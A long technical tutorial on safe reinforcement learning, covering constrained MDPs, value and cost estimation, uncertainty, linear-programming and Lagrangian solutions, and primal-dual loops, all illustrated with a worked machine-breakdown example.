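# Estimating a reinforcement learning agent's performance when its environment and feedback are unknown

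## Performance, constraints and what is unknown

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. Its performance depends on the environment as much as on the agent. Someone who knows exactly how the environment responds to every action can calculate the agent's performance before it acts. Usually nobody knows this, so people estimate performance from records of what happened when some agent took some actions. The estimate has an error, and how far a claim about the agent can be trusted depends on the bound on that error.

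### The Markov decision process

The standard model of the setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$, so a policy may randomise. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a policy as its expected discounted total reward:

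$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The expectation averages over the starting state, the policy's random choices and the environment's random responses. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is weighted by about 0.35. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the "effective horizon", which is 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Other work fixes a horizon of $H$ steps and adds up the rewards within each run of that length, called an episode, often without discounting.

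A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, which is never negative, and a budget $b$. The cost value $V_c^\pi$ of a policy follows the same formula with $c$ in place of $r$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways of writing a safety constraint, and one of the most popular is

$$\max_\pi V^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le b.$$

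The constrained optimum is the highest value any policy can reach within the budget. The feedback model consists of the reward and cost functions and how the agent observes them. It may be as unknown as the dynamics.

### A machine that can break down

A machine that is either working or broken illustrates these definitions. The agent can run it fast or slow while it works, but can only wait for the repair when it is broken.

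| State | Action | Reward | Cost | Probability that the next state is "broken" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Fast | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Working | Slow | 0.6 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Broken | Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The machine starts in the working state, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The cost value is the expected discounted number of steps the machine spends broken, and its budget is 1.5. A policy that depends only on the current state is defined by one number, the probability of choosing "fast" when the machine works. Running fast earns 0.4 more per step than running slow but quadruples the breakdown rate. The budget matters because always running slow stays within it, but always running fast earns more and exceeds it.

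### Competence takes more than a value

The value of an agent's policy doesn't by itself show how well the agent performs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a value of 6 is 60% of the upper bound at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 6% of it at $\gamma = 0.99$. The upper bound is also a poor benchmark, because the machine would have to run fast forever without a breakdown to reach 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and no policy can ensure that.

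A policy can also achieve a high value by ignoring the constraint. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested trained policies on PointGoal1, a simulated navigation task with hazards and a cost budget of 25 per episode. Policies trained with the SAC-Lagrangian algorithm had an average total reward of 25.4 and an average cost of 48, nearly twice the budget. Those trained with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) had an average cost of 19 but a total reward of only 2.9. SAC-Lagrangian therefore ranks far ahead on reward despite exceeding the budget. CPO ranks better on cost, but an agent can always reduce its cost by barely attempting the task.

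An agent's competence is therefore the value of its policy, reported with the cost value and compared with the constrained optimum. Comparing it with the best unconstrained policy would unfairly penalise the agent for the reward it gave up to stay within the budget. A policy that exceeds the budget can achieve a higher value than the constrained optimum, so a value above that optimum is evidence of a violation or a bad estimate, not of unusual skill.

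In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) require a learned policy's value to be within $\varepsilon$ of the constrained optimum. The policy must also satisfy the constraint, either with no violation ("strict feasibility") or with a violation of at most $\varepsilon$ ("relaxed feasibility"). They note that an optimal policy for a constrained MDP may have to be randomised, whereas an unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

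### Four kinds of limit

The simplest limit is a ban on listed state-action pairs, each of which the policy must give probability zero. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places such rules among the instantaneous constraints, which have to hold at each time step. Some of these come as a formula that a program can check numerically, and for others a system has to learn which pairs are acceptable. One way to enforce a ban is shielding, in which a separate mechanism intervenes when the policy proposes an unsafe action. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) points out that shielding typically needs an accurate model of the dynamics. A ban also controls outcomes only as far as its author understood what the permitted actions lead to. In the machine example, a ban on "fast" is trivial to check, but the remaining policy still breaks the machine in one working step out of twenty.

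Another limit keeps the policy close to a reference policy $\pi_0$. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is zero when two policies choose with identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. The constraint averages it over the states that the reference policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_0}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right] \le \kappa$$

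If the reference runs the working machine fast half of the time, a policy that does so 60% of the time has a divergence of 0.02 in that state, and one that does so 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.51. Wagner and colleagues apply this limit at each step of training, with the policy before the update as the reference. They do this because they predict the new policy's reward and cost from the old policy's behaviour, and the prediction is reliable only when the two policies behave similarly. The inequality does not include cost, so a policy that stays close to a high-cost reference will have a similarly high cost.

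The CMDP above sets a budget on expected total cost. This constraint is popular partly because a cost value has the same form as a value, which makes the two easy to combine in one calculation. Wagner and colleagues consider it appropriate for what they call soft constraints, such as resource consumption or wear and tear. They object to it where any cost means a catastrophe, since a positive budget for collisions permits some collisions.

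Such cases can use conditions that must hold at every step. In the version that Wachi and colleagues describe, the cost of each step must stay below a threshold with probability 1, and they mention planetary exploration and medical treatment as applications. These conditions usually lower the reward, and sometimes no policy can meet them. In the machine example, any threshold below 1 means that the machine must never break, but both "fast" and "slow" can break it.

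The every-step condition and the expected budget coincide only when the budget is zero. Costs are never negative, so a policy whose expected total cost is zero almost surely never incurs any. Wachi and colleagues partly connect the two for positive budgets by showing that requiring the total cost to stay within budget in every single run is equivalent to requiring each step to cost no more than the remaining budget. The agent then has to track its accumulated cost, and the per-step threshold changes during the run.

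Robotics often also calls for a limit on the probability that an episode ever reaches an unsafe state. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress that this is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost. If the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most 0.01, the probability of any unsafe step is also at most 0.01. The converse fails because an agent that rarely enters an unsafe state may stay unsafe for many steps when it does.

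### Within budget on average, over budget in single episodes

Tetteh and Fleming give an example with a budget of 25 per episode. A policy incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100, four times the budget, in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, so it satisfies the constraint as written. Whether the policy is acceptable depends on whether low costs in some episodes can offset high costs in others, as they can for energy use but not for injuries to different patients.

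Their measurements suggest that the example is plausible. They tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, running each trained policy for 100 episodes, and the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of those policies also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes, so their failure was visible without looking at the worst ones. The CPO policies are a clearer example of hidden failure, because their average cost of 19 was under the budget while their worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

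The machine behaves in the same way, even under the cautious policy. If it breaks in the first step and the first repair attempt fails, the discounted cost is already $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$, which exceeds 1.5. Under "slow" this happens with probability $0.05 \times 0.5$, or once in 40 runs, and later breakdowns cause more runs to exceed 1.5.

### Randomness and ignorance

An observer cannot predict how a run of the machine will go, for two reasons. The first is inherent randomness, called aleatoric uncertainty. Even someone who knows that "fast" breaks the machine with probability 0.2 cannot tell whether it will break this time. The second is lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. Someone who does not know the 0.2 has to estimate it. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the example of an agent built to play arcade games. Its designer has epistemic uncertainty about which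 game's dynamics the agent will meet. If the game turns out to be Tetris, there is also aleatoric uncertainty, because the shape of the next piece is random however well anyone knows the rules.

More data reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. After 100 steps of "fast", the observed breakdown frequency has a standard error of 0.04, and after 10,000 steps the standard error is 0.004, but the machine still breaks in one fast step out of five. A value or cost value averages over the environment's randomness, so uncertainty about the value of a given policy is epistemic and shrinks with suitable data. The one-in-40 risk of going over budget so early under "slow" is aleatoric. More data would give a more precise estimate of that risk, but only a different policy or machine would lower it.

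### Three ways to get data

How quickly a learner reduces its uncertainty depends on how it can query the environment. The least restrictive option is a generative model, which Chi and colleagues define as a simulator that takes any state and action the learner names and returns an independent draw of the next state. The learner could, for example, sample what happens to a broken machine a thousand times without having to break one. Theorists like this setting because it separates the statistical problem from the problem of reaching the states of interest, but it is often unrealistic. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) notes that in large problems the agent may not know which states exist, so it cannot name them. The paper instead uses a simulator that can return to states the agent has already visited, which most simulators can support by saving their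 state.

In online interaction, the learner runs a policy from the starting state and sees what follows. It learns about the repair probability only when the machine breaks, which takes 20 working steps on average under "slow". Collecting data now also causes real breakdowns. The learner's problem is harder if it must respect the budget while collecting data rather than only afterwards.

A fixed log removes that danger, because the learner never touches the environment. In this setting, called offline or batch reinforcement learning, it learns from records that someone else's policy produced. Chi and colleagues single out two difficulties: the logged policy visits states and actions in different proportions from the policy of interest, and it may hardly visit some of them. For example, if an operator always ran the machine fast, even a log of a million steps may hold no evidence about how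 often "slow" breaks the machine, and adding more steps from the same operator would not help.

### What a 1 − δ statement promises

Because data are random, an unlucky data set can always mislead, so guarantees in this field come with a stated probability of failure, $\delta$. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the standard form. The learner gets a fixed number of episodes and then names a policy. Its algorithm is "probably approximately correct", or $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-PAC, if the probability that the policy's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimal value is at most $\delta$. The confidence level is $1-\delta$.

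That probability describes the procedure over repeated draws of the data. Suppose an observer watches 100 fast steps and computes an interval for the breakdown probability with $\delta = 0.05$. Another 100 steps would give a somewhat different interval. If the method is valid, at least 95% of such data sets yield an interval that contains the true probability, 0.2. The observer cannot tell whether a particular interval contains it. The statement also does not limit how far off the result may be in the remaining cases.

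Mestres and colleagues need both a safety level and a confidence level, which are easily confused. They write $\delta$ for the tolerated probability that an episode leaves the safe set, and $\bar{\delta}$ for the probability that their estimates fail at a given training update. A bound that holds with 99% confidence may still allow one episode in ten to leave the safe set.

Failure probabilities also add up. The guarantee of Mestres and colleagues holds across $K$ successive updates with probability at least $1 - K\bar{\delta}$, so with $\bar{\delta} = 0.001$ it holds across 100 updates with probability at least 90%. Even a single report of competence contains at least two claims, one about value and one about cost. If each holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence.

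All of this holds only if the assumptions behind the calculation are true, including that the agent will act in the same environment that produced the data. If the machine wears out and the probability that "fast" breaks it rises to 0.3, an earlier interval around 0.2 keeps its nominal 95% level but describes the machine as it was before the wear.

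## Computing performance under a constraint in a known environment

In a known environment, solving a small system of linear equations gives the value and cost value of a given policy. Finding the constrained optimum takes more work, but the calculation is still exact and, for the machine, can be done by hand.

### The value of a given policy

A fixed policy $\pi$ leaves no choices open. Averaging over its actions gives one reward for each state and one probability for each pair of states:

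$$r_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a), \qquad P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

Let $V(s)$ be the value of the policy when the run starts in state $s$. The discounted total splits into the first reward and everything after it. The later part is itself a discounted total that starts one step later from the next state, so it contributes $\gamma$ times the value of that state. The result is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

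$$V(s) = r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, V(s')$$

There is one equation and one unknown per state. In matrix form the system is $V = r + \gamma P V$, and moving the last term to the left gives

$$V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r.$$

The inverse exists for $\gamma < 1$ because it equals the convergent sum $I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots$. The entry of $P^t$ in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the probability of being in $s'$ after $t$ steps from $s$, so the same entry of the inverse is the expected discounted number of steps that the policy spends in $s'$ after starting in $s$. The inverse does not depend on $r$, so multiplying it by $c$ instead gives the cost value.

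For the machine under "always fast", with the working state first,

$$I - 0.9P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.28 & -0.18 \\ -0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - 0.9P)^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.073}\begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0.18 \\ 0.45 & 0.28 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 7.534 & 2.466 \\ 6.164 & 3.836 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The machine starts in the working state, so the top row applies. It spends 7.534 discounted steps working, each with reward 1, and 2.466 broken, each with cost 1, so the value is 7.53 and the cost value is 2.47. Each row adds up to 10, the effective horizon, which is a check on the arithmetic.

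Under "always slow", the breakdown probability falls to 0.05 and the top row becomes 9.244 and 0.756. The reward is 0.6 per working step, so the value is $0.6 \times 9.244 = 5.55$. The cost value is 0.76.

"Always fast" therefore exceeds the budget of 1.5 by 0.97, while "always slow" stays 0.74 below it. No policy has a lower cost value than "always slow", because it has the lowest breakdown probability at every working step. The Slater constant, which is the gap between the budget and the lowest cost value any policy can reach, is therefore $1.5 - 0.756 = 0.74$. A negative gap would mean that no policy meets the budget.

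### From policies to visits

The best policy presumably mixes the two speeds. Suppose it picks "fast" with probability $p$ at each working step. Repeating the matrix calculation gives the value

$$V(p) = (0.6 + 0.4p) \cdot \frac{0.55}{0.0595 + 0.0135p}.$$

The probability appears in the denominator because running fast now also reduces the number of working steps later. With one unknown this is harmless. With thousands of states, maximising such an expression directly is awkward, since the value is a non-linear function of the policy. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) takes the standard way round the problem from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs. The unknowns become the numbers of visits to state-action pairs instead of the action probabilities. The discounted occupancy measure of a policy is

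$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value is then the sum of reward times visits, and the cost value is the sum of cost times visits. Both are linear in $x$.

Not every list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy, since an agent can only leave a state as often as it gets there. With $\mu(s)$ for the probability of starting in $s$, the full linear programme is

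$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, x(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s, \\
& \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\, x(s,a) \le b, \\
& x(s,a) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } s, a.
\end{aligned}$$

In each equality constraint, the left side counts all visits to $s$, whatever action the agent takes there. The right side counts the same visits as either starts of the run in $s$ or arrivals from some pair $(s',a')$ one step earlier, with arrivals multiplied by $\gamma$ for the one-step delay. Adding these equations over all states gives a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$ visits. The next line is the budget constraint, and a problem with several budgets has one such line for each. The last line requires the numbers of visits to be nonnegative.

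Any solution can be turned back into a policy by dividing:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}$$

In a state that is never visited, the choice of action makes no difference. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves that this policy reproduces $x$ exactly, even when $x$ came from a policy that used the entire history of the run. The search can therefore be limited to stationary policies, which look only at the current state, because one of them can always match the value and cost of a policy with memory.

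### The machine solved

Let $f$ be the discounted visits to "fast", $l$ those to "slow" and $w$ the discounted steps spent broken. The programme is to maximise $f + 0.6\,l$ subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
f + l &= 1 + 0.9\,(0.8f + 0.95\,l + 0.5w) \\
w &= 0.9\,(0.2f + 0.05\,l + 0.5w) \\
w &\le 1.5, \qquad f, l, w \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the two equations gives $f + l + w = 10$, so $l = 10 - w - f$. Putting this into the second equation leaves $0.135f = 0.595w - 0.45$, or $f = 4.407w - 3.333$. The objective then depends on $w$ alone:

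$$f + 0.6\,l = 6 - 0.6w + 0.4f = 4.667 + 1.163w$$

Running fast more often raises both the value and the time spent broken, so the optimum uses the whole budget, $w = 1.5$. This gives $f = 3.278$, $l = 5.222$ and a value of $3.278 + 0.6 \times 5.222 = 6.41$. The machine works for 8.5 discounted steps and runs fast in 3.278 of them, so the optimal stationary policy picks "fast" with probability $3.278/8.5 = 0.386$.

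The formula holds only between $w = 0.756$, where $f$ reaches zero ("always slow"), and $w = 2.466$, where $l$ reaches zero ("always fast").

### Why the optimum randomises

The machine has only two deterministic policies, and only "always slow" meets the budget. Randomising between the speeds achieves a value 0.86 higher than "always slow" does. In an ordinary MDP, randomising never improves on the best deterministic policy, because the agent can choose the best action in each state every time. With a budget, the agent may be able to take the action that is best on reward alone only part of the time.

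There are two ways to randomise here. One is to draw a policy before the run and keep it throughout, which *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) calls a mixing policy. If the operator draws "always fast" with probability $\alpha$, the cost value is the corresponding average, and it equals the budget when

$$2.466\,\alpha + 0.756\,(1 - \alpha) = 1.5, \qquad \alpha = \frac{0.744}{1.709} = 0.435.$$

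The value is $0.435 \times 7.534 + 0.565 \times 5.546 = 6.41$, the same as for the stationary policy.

The other way is to randomise at every working step, and the right probability of choosing fast is then 0.386. This is lower than the 0.435 used to choose whole runs because an always-fast run has fewer working steps than an always-slow one (7.53 against 9.24), so fast runs make up a smaller share of working steps than of runs. Using 0.435 at every step would give a cost value of 1.59 and exceed the budget.

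A single random draw at the start replaces a draw at every working step. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions accountability, reproducibility and explainability as reasons why randomising is hard to defend in practice, for example when chance decides what a website's customers see. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) shows that there are optimal policies that randomise at most as many times in any run as there are constraints, whereas a stationary policy may have to randomise infinitely often. A stationary policy need not randomise in many states, because a linear programme that has an optimum always has one with no more non-zero variables than constraints. With a single budget, such an optimum uses two actions in at most one of the visited states.

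Restricting the agent to deterministic policies can increase the computation required as well as reduce the reward. The blog post proves that deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of value constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The linear programme, by contrast, can be solved efficiently with standard solvers.

The optimum also depends on where the run starts. In an ordinary MDP one policy is best from every starting state, but Tercan and Ozay (2025) stress in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that this no longer holds under constraints. If the machine starts broken one time in ten, the constant 1 in the first equation becomes 0.9 and a constant 0.1 is added to the second. The optimal probability of "fast" drops from 0.386 to 0.298 and the value from 6.41 to 6.11. If the machine always starts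 broken, even "always slow" costs 2.44, so no policy meets the budget. A constrained optimum is therefore a fair benchmark only for an agent whose runs start with the same state probabilities.

### The price of the budget

The linear programme handles reward and cost together. The Lagrangian form folds the cost into the reward, so that software for ordinary MDPs can do most of the work. It charges the agent a price $\lambda \ge 0$, the multiplier, for each unit of cost above the budget and refunds the same price for each unit below:

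$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V^\pi - \lambda\,(V_c^\pi - b)$$

Suppose an adversary sets $\lambda$ to minimize $L$ after seeing the policy. If the policy exceeds the budget, the adversary can drive $L$ to minus infinity by raising $\lambda$ without limit. If the policy is within the budget, the adversary's best choice is $\lambda = 0$ (or any $\lambda$ if the cost exactly equals the budget), which leaves $L = V^\pi$. So $\max_\pi \min_\lambda L$ is the original constrained problem.

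Now reverse the order and fix the price first:

$$g(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda) = \lambda b + \max_\pi V^\pi_{r - \lambda c}$$

The last term is the best value in an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$. For every $\lambda$, $g(\lambda)$ is at least the constrained optimum, because the penalty term never lowers the value of a policy within the budget and may raise it. The dual value is the lowest of these bounds over all $\lambda$. Strong duality means that the dual value equals the constrained optimum.

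This result isn't obvious, because $V^\pi$ is not a concave function of the policy. The proof in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) rewrites the problem in terms of the occupancy measure, which makes it a linear programme, so standard duality theory applies. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already shown that there is no duality gap for certain problems with countably infinite state spaces.

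This holds for the machine. For any value of $\lambda$, $L$ is $7.534 - 2.466\lambda + 1.5\lambda$ under "always fast" and $5.546 - 0.756\lambda + 1.5\lambda$ under "always slow".

| Price $\lambda$ | $L$, always fast | $L$, always slow | $g(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.53 | 5.55 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 6.57 | 6.29 | 6.57 |
| 1.163 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| 1.5 | 6.09 | 6.66 | 6.66 |

The lowest $g(\lambda)$ lies where the two lines cross, at

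$$\lambda^* = \frac{7.534 - 5.546}{2.466 - 0.756} = 1.16.$$

The multiplier is also the slope in $4.667 + 1.163w$, so raising the budget by 0.1 raises the best attainable value by 0.116. In general, this rate holds only for small changes in the budget. Tercan and Ozay show that the multiplier at the original budget, times the increase in the budget, gives an upper bound on the gain. For the machine, the resulting bound on the value is exact at a budget of 2, where it is 6.99. At a budget of 3 the bound is 8.16, but the true optimum is 7.53, because "always fast" uses only 2.47 of the budget and the rest can't raise the value further.

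The multiplier also makes it possible to verify a claimed optimum without solving the problem again. At $\lambda = 1.163$, a discounted total of $r - \lambda c$ is worth at most 4.667 from the working state and 1.704 from the broken one. To check this, one puts both numbers into the Bellman equation:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{fast:}\quad & 1 + 0.72 \times 4.667 + 0.18 \times 1.704 = 4.667 \\
\text{slow:}\quad & 0.6 + 0.855 \times 4.667 + 0.045 \times 1.704 = 4.667 \\
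\text{wait:}\quad & -1.163 + 0.45 \times 4.667 + 0.45 \times 1.704 = 1.704
\end{aligned}$$

No action does better than the stated numbers, so no policy within the budget can have a value above $4.667 + 1.163 \times 1.5 = 6.41$.

The Slater constant limits how high the price can go. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, give the bound

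$$\lambda^* \le \frac{V^* - V^{\bar\pi}}{\xi},$$

where $V^*$ is the constrained optimum and $\bar\pi$ is any policy that stays at least $\xi > 0$ below the budget. For "always slow" this is $(6.411 - 5.546)/0.744 = 1.163$, which happens to be exact. A user who does not yet know $V^*$ can replace the numerator with $1/(1-\gamma)$ and gets 13.4. With a budget of 0.8, the Slater constant would be 0.044 and the cruder bound 229, although the true price would still be 1.16. A nearly infeasible budget does not necessarily have a high price, but a user has less basis for ruling one out.

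### Alternating between policy and price

The primal-dual loop searches for the policy and the price together. In the version that Vaswani and colleagues analyse, adapted here to a cost budget, each iteration has two parts:

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_{r - \lambda_t c}, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,U]}\big(\lambda_t + \eta\,(V_c^{\pi_t} - b)\big)$$

Any solver for ordinary MDPs can do the first part. Policy iteration, for instance, evaluates the current policy with the Bellman equation, chooses the best action in each state given those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. For the machine at $\lambda = 0$, starting from "always slow", the values are 5.546 when working and 4.538 when broken. One fast step followed by "always slow" is worth $1 + 0.72 \times 5.546 + 0.18 \times 4.538 = 5.81$. This is more than 5.546, so policy iteration switches to "fast", after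 which the policy no longer changes.

The second part raises the price if the policy exceeded the budget and lowers it if the policy stayed below. The step size $\eta$ controls by how much, and the clip keeps the price between 0 and a limit $U$ set above $\lambda^*$. Vaswani and colleagues run the loop on a model estimated from samples, but it works the same way on the true one. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $U = 2$, the machine produces this sequence:

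| Iteration | Price $\lambda$ | Best policy at that price | Cost value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Always fast | 2.47 |
| 1 | 0.48 | Always fast | 2.47 |
| 2 | 0.97 | Always fast | 2.47 |
| 3 | 1.45 | Always slow | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1.08 | Always fast | 2.47 |
| 5 | 1.56 | Always slow | 0.76 |
| 6 | 1.19 | Always slow | 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.82 | Always fast | 2.47 |

The policies never settle, but their average cost converges to the budget. Each iteration adds $\eta$ times the excess over the budget to the multiplier $\lambda$, so the average excess after $T$ iterations is $\lambda_T/(\eta T)$. The multiplier increases only when it is below 1.163, and by 0.48 each time, so it can't rise above 1.65. After 20 iterations, the loop has chosen each speed ten times, and the average cost is 1.61. After 1,000 iterations, the average exceeds the budget by at most 0.0033.

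The general guarantee is much weaker. Vaswani and colleagues prove that the mixture of all policies is within $\varepsilon$ of the constrained optimum, and exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$, after

$$T = \frac{4U^2}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\left[1 + \frac{1}{(U - \lambda^*)^2}\right]$$

iterations with a suitably small step size. For the machine with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $U = 2$ that is about 390,000 iterations, whereas the loop above gets there in 33. The theorem covers every CMDP, so the difference is no reason to doubt it, but the formula is a poor guide to running time on an easy problem. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extend the theorem to $d$ constraints, and there the number of iterations grows with $d^2$.

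### When the last policy breaks the budget

Most people who run such a loop keep the policy from the final iteration. For the machine, that policy is either "always fast", which exceeds the budget by 64%, or "always slow", whose value is 0.86 below the best achievable within the budget. Running more iterations or using a smaller step doesn't help, because one of these deterministic policies is strictly best at every Lagrange multiplier except exactly 1.163, and neither is the constrained optimum.

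Knowing the exact Lagrange multiplier would not solve the problem either. At 1.163, every mixture of "fast" and "slow" has the same $L$, including the two deterministic policies, so a solver may return any of them. Ding and colleagues use "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that finding the right multiplier turns a CMDP into an ordinary MDP. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays uniformly at random, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only uniformly random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

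The mixture policy avoids the problem in theory. Buckley and colleagues implement it by drawing one of the stored policies uniformly at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this requires storing every policy, and that the constraint then holds only in expectation over the draw. If an operator draws once and installs the result permanently, the machine will have an expected cost of either 2.47 or 0.76, not the average of 1.5. That seems a decisive objection for a single machine whose breakdowns injure people, but it matters much less for a large fleet with a common repair budget and a separate draw for each machine.

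In a small known model, averaging the occupancy measures of the stored policies and dividing as before gives a single stationary policy with the same value and cost value as the mixture. In large problems, the occupancy measure is too large to write down, so researchers have looked for loops whose last policy is good by itself.

A common approach is to reward randomness in the policy. Lu and colleagues add $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s)$, at each step. Entropy is zero for a deterministic choice and highest when all actions are equally likely. With this bonus, each price has exactly one best policy, which changes smoothly with the price instead of jumping. With $\tau = 0.1$, the best policy for the machine at a price of 1.32 picks "fast" with probability 0.386 and costs exactly 1.5. The loop with $\eta = 0.5$ then converges, and near the solution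 each iteration removes about 44% of the remaining error in the price. In general, the bonus moves the solution away from the constrained optimum, but it doesn't here because the machine's policy has only one free number, which the budget determines. A smaller $\tau$ reduces this bias but makes the policy change more sharply with the price, so the loop needs smaller steps.

In the worst case, the last policy converges slowly. Lu and colleagues replace the full solution of the inner MDP with $K$ partial improvements of the policy, and the work needed for error $\varepsilon$ then grows as $1/\varepsilon^{2 + 3/2^K}$, up to logarithmic factors. At $K = 1$ the exponent is 3.5, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 3,000 times as much work. As $K$ grows, the exponent approaches 2 and the increase in work approaches a factor of 100. Many earlier results assume that a run can start in any state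 with positive probability. Lu and colleagues don't need this assumption, which the machine violates because it always starts in the working state. Ding and colleagues add that tightening the budget slightly can remove the last policy's remaining violation of the constraint. This technique matters more once the model is uncertain.

The result also depends on how fast the policy and the Lagrange multiplier are updated relative to each other. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates a problem with one state and two actions. The policy converged to the constrained optimum, with oscillations on the way, when the multiplier changed faster than the policy, but it kept swinging between the two deterministic extremes when the policy changed faster. The loop above is an extreme case of a fast policy because it recomputes the best policy from scratch for every small change in the multiplier.

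### Forbidden actions and a reference policy

A ban on listed state-action pairs makes the calculation easier. The linear programme omits the variable $x(s,a)$ for each forbidden pair, and policy iteration compares only the allowed actions. If "fast" is forbidden, the machine's optimal policy is "always slow", with a value of 5.55. If "slow" is forbidden instead, the only remaining policy has a cost of 2.47, which exceeds the budget of 1.5.

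Errors arise when someone computes a policy without the ban and a separate mechanism then enforces the ban. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model such a mechanism as one that sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. If the first action is forbidden, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. They prove that the agent's true value is the value of the executed policy, so the Bellman equation needs the rescaled probabilities. They also show that the usual optimality equation, if it still includes the forbidden actions, yields the policy that would be best without any ban. For the machine, the predicted value is then 7.53 and the actual value is 5.55. In larger problems the policy itself may be poor, for instance if it takes a long detour to a state whose only useful action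 is forbidden.

A limit on the distance from a reference policy $\pi_0$ complicates the calculation, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the ratios $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$ and is not linear in the visits. If the divergence is limited separately in each state, the problem is still convex and standard solvers can handle it. Limiting the average divergence over states, the form introduced earlier, can make the problem non-convex.

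The machine has only one state with a choice, so the limit reduces to a range for $p$. Suppose the reference policy runs fast half of the time. It then spends 83% of its discounted steps in the working state, and the averaged constraint is

$$0.83 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.25}{p(1-p)} \le \kappa.$$

For $\kappa = 0.05$ this allows any $p$ from 0.33 to 0.67. The constrained optimum at 0.386 lies inside this range, so the limit does not change the solution. If $\kappa$ is below 0.022, every permitted policy exceeds the budget and the problem has no solution, even though each constraint can be met on its own. If the reference policy runs fast only 10% of the time and $\kappa = 0.02$, the limit caps $p$ at about 0.175. The best value is then 5.96, with a cost of 1.11, and a looser budget would not raise the value.

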